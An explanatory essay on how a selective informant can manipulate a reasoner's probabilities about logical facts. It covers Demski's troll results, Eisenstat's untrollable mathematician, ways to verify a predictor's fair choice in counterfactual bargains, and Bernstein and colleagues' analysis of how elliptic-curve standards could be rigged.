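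The troll needs a theorem that the mathematician considers no more than 50% likely if x is true. A proof due mainly to Scott Garrabrant shows that there always is one. If there weren't, the mathematician would give every provable statement more than a 50% chance, supposing x, and every disprovable statement less. A program could then separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones by calculating the mathematician's probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do that. The argument covers any reasoner whose probabilities are computable, obey the basic rules of logic and give no theorem a probability of zero. The troll can also use the trick in reverse to raise the probability of x, and can move it up and down as often as it likes until someone proves or disproves x.

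This could cost an agent money in a bargain. In the power-tower example, the agent pays $10 if the digit is even and can receive $9 if it is odd. If both are equally likely, paying is worth −$0.50 on average, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor first proves one well-chosen theorem of the form "if this digit is even, then y", the agent's probability of an even digit falls to 1/3 and paying appears to be worth $2.67. An agent that fixes its policy at this point will pay, and the predictor, which knew that the digit was even, collects $10. At Nesov's stakes, a predictor could instead make the agent turn down a good bargain by proving seven theorems that each double the odds of an even digit. These would raise the probability of an even digit from 50% to 99.2%, just above the break-even point.

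The mathematician is misled because half of the evidence is missing. If the troll also proved "if x is false, then y", the two proofs together would prove y, and the probability of x in the table above would return to 1/2. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that if a theorem-prover always found the second proof right after the first, the probability would fluctuate only within a certain range.

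Someone at MIRI told Demski that the mathematician's mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If you see coloured balls taken from a ball pit, your conclusions about the rest should depend on whether someone is picking them at random. Grünwald and Halpern made the same point about Monty Hall. A mathematician who expected the troll to show evidence against x would have little reason to adjust their belief in x when it did, but Demski had not found a good way to model this.

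His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, shows that one version of the idea fails. He considers a statement x that nobody can prove or disprove, and a troll that works through every theorem of arithmetic, proving that x implies each one. Even if a mathematician has more computing power than the troll and a good model of what it will do next, the mathematician's probability for x falls towards zero. Otherwise, the mathematician's probabilities would give a computable way to find a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. The mathematician can still resist by proving the theorems first, provided the troll doesn't influence the order in which the mathematician looks for them. Demski was more worried that an agent's own search for proofs might happen to follow a misleading order.

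### A reasoner that can't be trolled

In January 2018 Demski published a solution by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's reasoner has a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance. It imagines that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time and announces them, skipping any that simple logic shows to contradict earlier ones. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the chance that nature announces it at some point. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it updates on nature having announced that sentence at that step, so it takes some account of how it learned the sentence.

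As long as neither S nor its negation contradicts the earlier announcements, nature could announce either one next. The probability of S therefore can't fall below μ(S) or rise above 1 − μ(not S), whatever the troll proves. The reasoner's probabilities also converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order.

However, these limits can be very wide. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version, pointed out that the chances in μ have to add up to 1, so only a finite number of sentences can have a chance above any given size (fewer than 100 can be above 1%, for example). If μ gives a one in a billion chance to "the millionth digit of pi is even", a troll may be able to lower its probability to nearly one in a billion. A predictor with millions of digits to choose from can easily find one like this.

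Eisenstat's reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting what it sees. Another commenter called its defence "a bit cheaty" for this reason. A person who kept seeing blue blocks taken from a pile they believed was mostly red would start to expect another blue one, but this reasoner keeps expecting draws from μ. It limits the damage a selective informant can do, but an agent that used it would still need another way to check the predictor's choice.

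### Four ways to check

The assessments in this part come from the terms of the bargain, not from a published source. They assume, as before, that the predictor is honest but may choose facts to suit itself.

The agent can start by reading the predictor's program, if the predictor will show it. It can see whether the program searches through several digits, sets the terms after calculating the digit, or stops when the digit favours the agent. It can also see whether the program uses its forecast of the agent to choose which digit to present. But if the program just contains the number 1,000,000, the agent can tell that the program always uses the millionth digit, but not whether its author had looked that digit up first or had written and discarded other programs. A program may also be too complicated for the agent to analyse.

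If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit counts against the agent, the agent no longer has to worry about who knew the digit, only about the toss. The predictor could toss in private until it gets the result it wants, or leave when the result favours the agent. The agent should watch the toss, or get the predictor to state that it tossed once and would have gone ahead whichever way the coin landed. A predictor good enough to forecast the coin could also time the toss to get the result it wants, so the agent needs a coin that the predictor can't forecast.

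The predictor and the agent can also choose the digit together. Each supplies a number from 0 to 999,999. They add the numbers, keep the last six digits of the sum, add 1, and use the digit of pi at that position. If one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, every position from 1 to 1,000,000 is equally likely, so neither of them can search for a digit that helps or hurts the agent.

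This goes wrong if the agent makes up its number, because the predictor might forecast it. Suppose the predictor wants to use the digit at position 1,000,000 and foresees that the agent will say 271,828. The predictor then says 728,171, and the two numbers add up to 999,999. The agent should instead roll dice that the predictor can't forecast, after the predictor has named its number. They also need to agree beforehand on the losing side and the range of positions. The predictor can still walk away once it sees which digit they have chosen, unless it has promised not to.

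Finally, before it calculates the digit, the predictor can publish the position, the losing side and a promise to go ahead, so that it can't change the terms to fit the answer. A dated notice proves that the terms existed by that date, but not that the calculation came later. The predictor could reassure the agent by choosing a fact that nobody could calculate at the time, but somebody has to be able to calculate it later. The first digit of the tower of 7.6 trillion 3s wouldn't work, because the predictor could never find out which branch applied.

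Sealed commitments hide their terms until the predictor opens them, so a predictor could seal seven commitments about seven digits and open one that went against the agent. This is the same as searching through seven coins, which makes paying worth −$21.09 at Nesov's stakes. To prevent this, the predictor would have to list all its commitments publicly and open every one.

These methods work better together. A predictor could publish its terms, its number and a promise to go ahead, and the agent could then roll dice in front of it to finish choosing the position. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. At Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy if the chance of fair selection is above about 2%, so even a weak check may be enough. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent needs much stronger evidence.

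### Natural-looking numbers

A predictor might instead take its position from a famous number, such as the first few digits of e. This looks fair because the predictor didn't choose those digits. Cryptographers use the same idea, and some have measured how much freedom it leaves whoever uses it.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a large share of internet traffic, and its users rely on published standards that specify which curve to use. Someone who chose a curve and secretly knew of a weakness in it could read the traffic. Designers in many areas of cryptography therefore use "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", which they take from familiar constants to show that they haven't hidden anything. One common algorithm uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64, and others use square roots of small numbers, the golden ratio or 1/π.

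*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) is a mock guide for a saboteur called Jerry. Jerry knows of a weakness in a small fraction of the curves that the public considers safe, and he needs to get one of these curves accepted as a standard. The guide estimates how much effort this would take. It doesn't claim that anyone sabotaged a real standard, and its "weaknesses" are harmless patterns that stand in for real ones.

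Some standards come with a seed, a number that anyone can put through a scrambling procedure called a hash to get the curve. This proves that the curve came from the seed, but not that the seed was the first one tried. To demonstrate this, Bernstein and colleagues looked for seeds whose curves had a parameter beginning with BADA55EC in hexadecimal (base-16 notation). Only one seed in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, has this property. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable 256-bit curve within seven hours.

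The figures are consistent. Each card tried 170 million seeds a second, so the cluster tried about 7 billion a second. At that rate it would have found the pattern about 1.6 times a second, or about 41,000 times in seven hours. The search took hours because the curve also had to pass strict security tests, which only a small fraction of curves do.

Familiar constants leave less freedom than seeds, but still a great deal. Bernstein and colleagues limited Jerry to 17 constants and their reciprocals. One of their curves uses the cosine of 1, which they expected the public to accept as readily as the sines already in use. Jerry can also vary other details of the procedure that turns a constant into a curve. They report that plausible variations on the method behind the Brainpool standard curves produce millions of candidates, enough for Jerry to find a curve with a weakness that affects only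 one in a million. A stricter method from Microsoft still produces hundreds of thousands of candidates, enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in 100,000.

A formula in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) makes it possible to check these claims. If a weakness affects a share ε of curves and Jerry can choose from N independent candidates, the chance that at least one is weak is

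1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If one candidate in a million has the weakness, the chance that at least one candidate has it is 63% among a million candidates and 95% among three million. If one in 100,000 has it, 300,000 candidates also give a 95% chance. The estimates are therefore reasonable, provided the public would accept that many variations. Bernstein and colleagues extrapolated that the public would, based on what it had accepted before.

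A predictor in a counterfactual bargain has a much easier task than Jerry, because about half of all digits are unfavourable. Suppose it takes one position in pi from each of the 17 constants and their reciprocals, and the 34 digits behave like independent coin tosses. The chance that all of them favour the agent is one in 2^34, or about one in 17 billion, so the predictor can almost always present an unfavourable digit and truthfully say that its position came from a famous constant. To trust that explanation, the agent would have to know that the predictor chose this constant, and a way of turning it into a position, before looking at any digits.

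The commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* wanted proof that the choice was non-adversarial, but was "not yet sure that is possible". The statement and the terms alone can't prove it, because a predictor that drew lots and one that searched a table can make identical offers. The agent has to rely on evidence of what the predictor did, and even if it watches a dice roll, it must still assume that the predictor couldn't forecast the dice.
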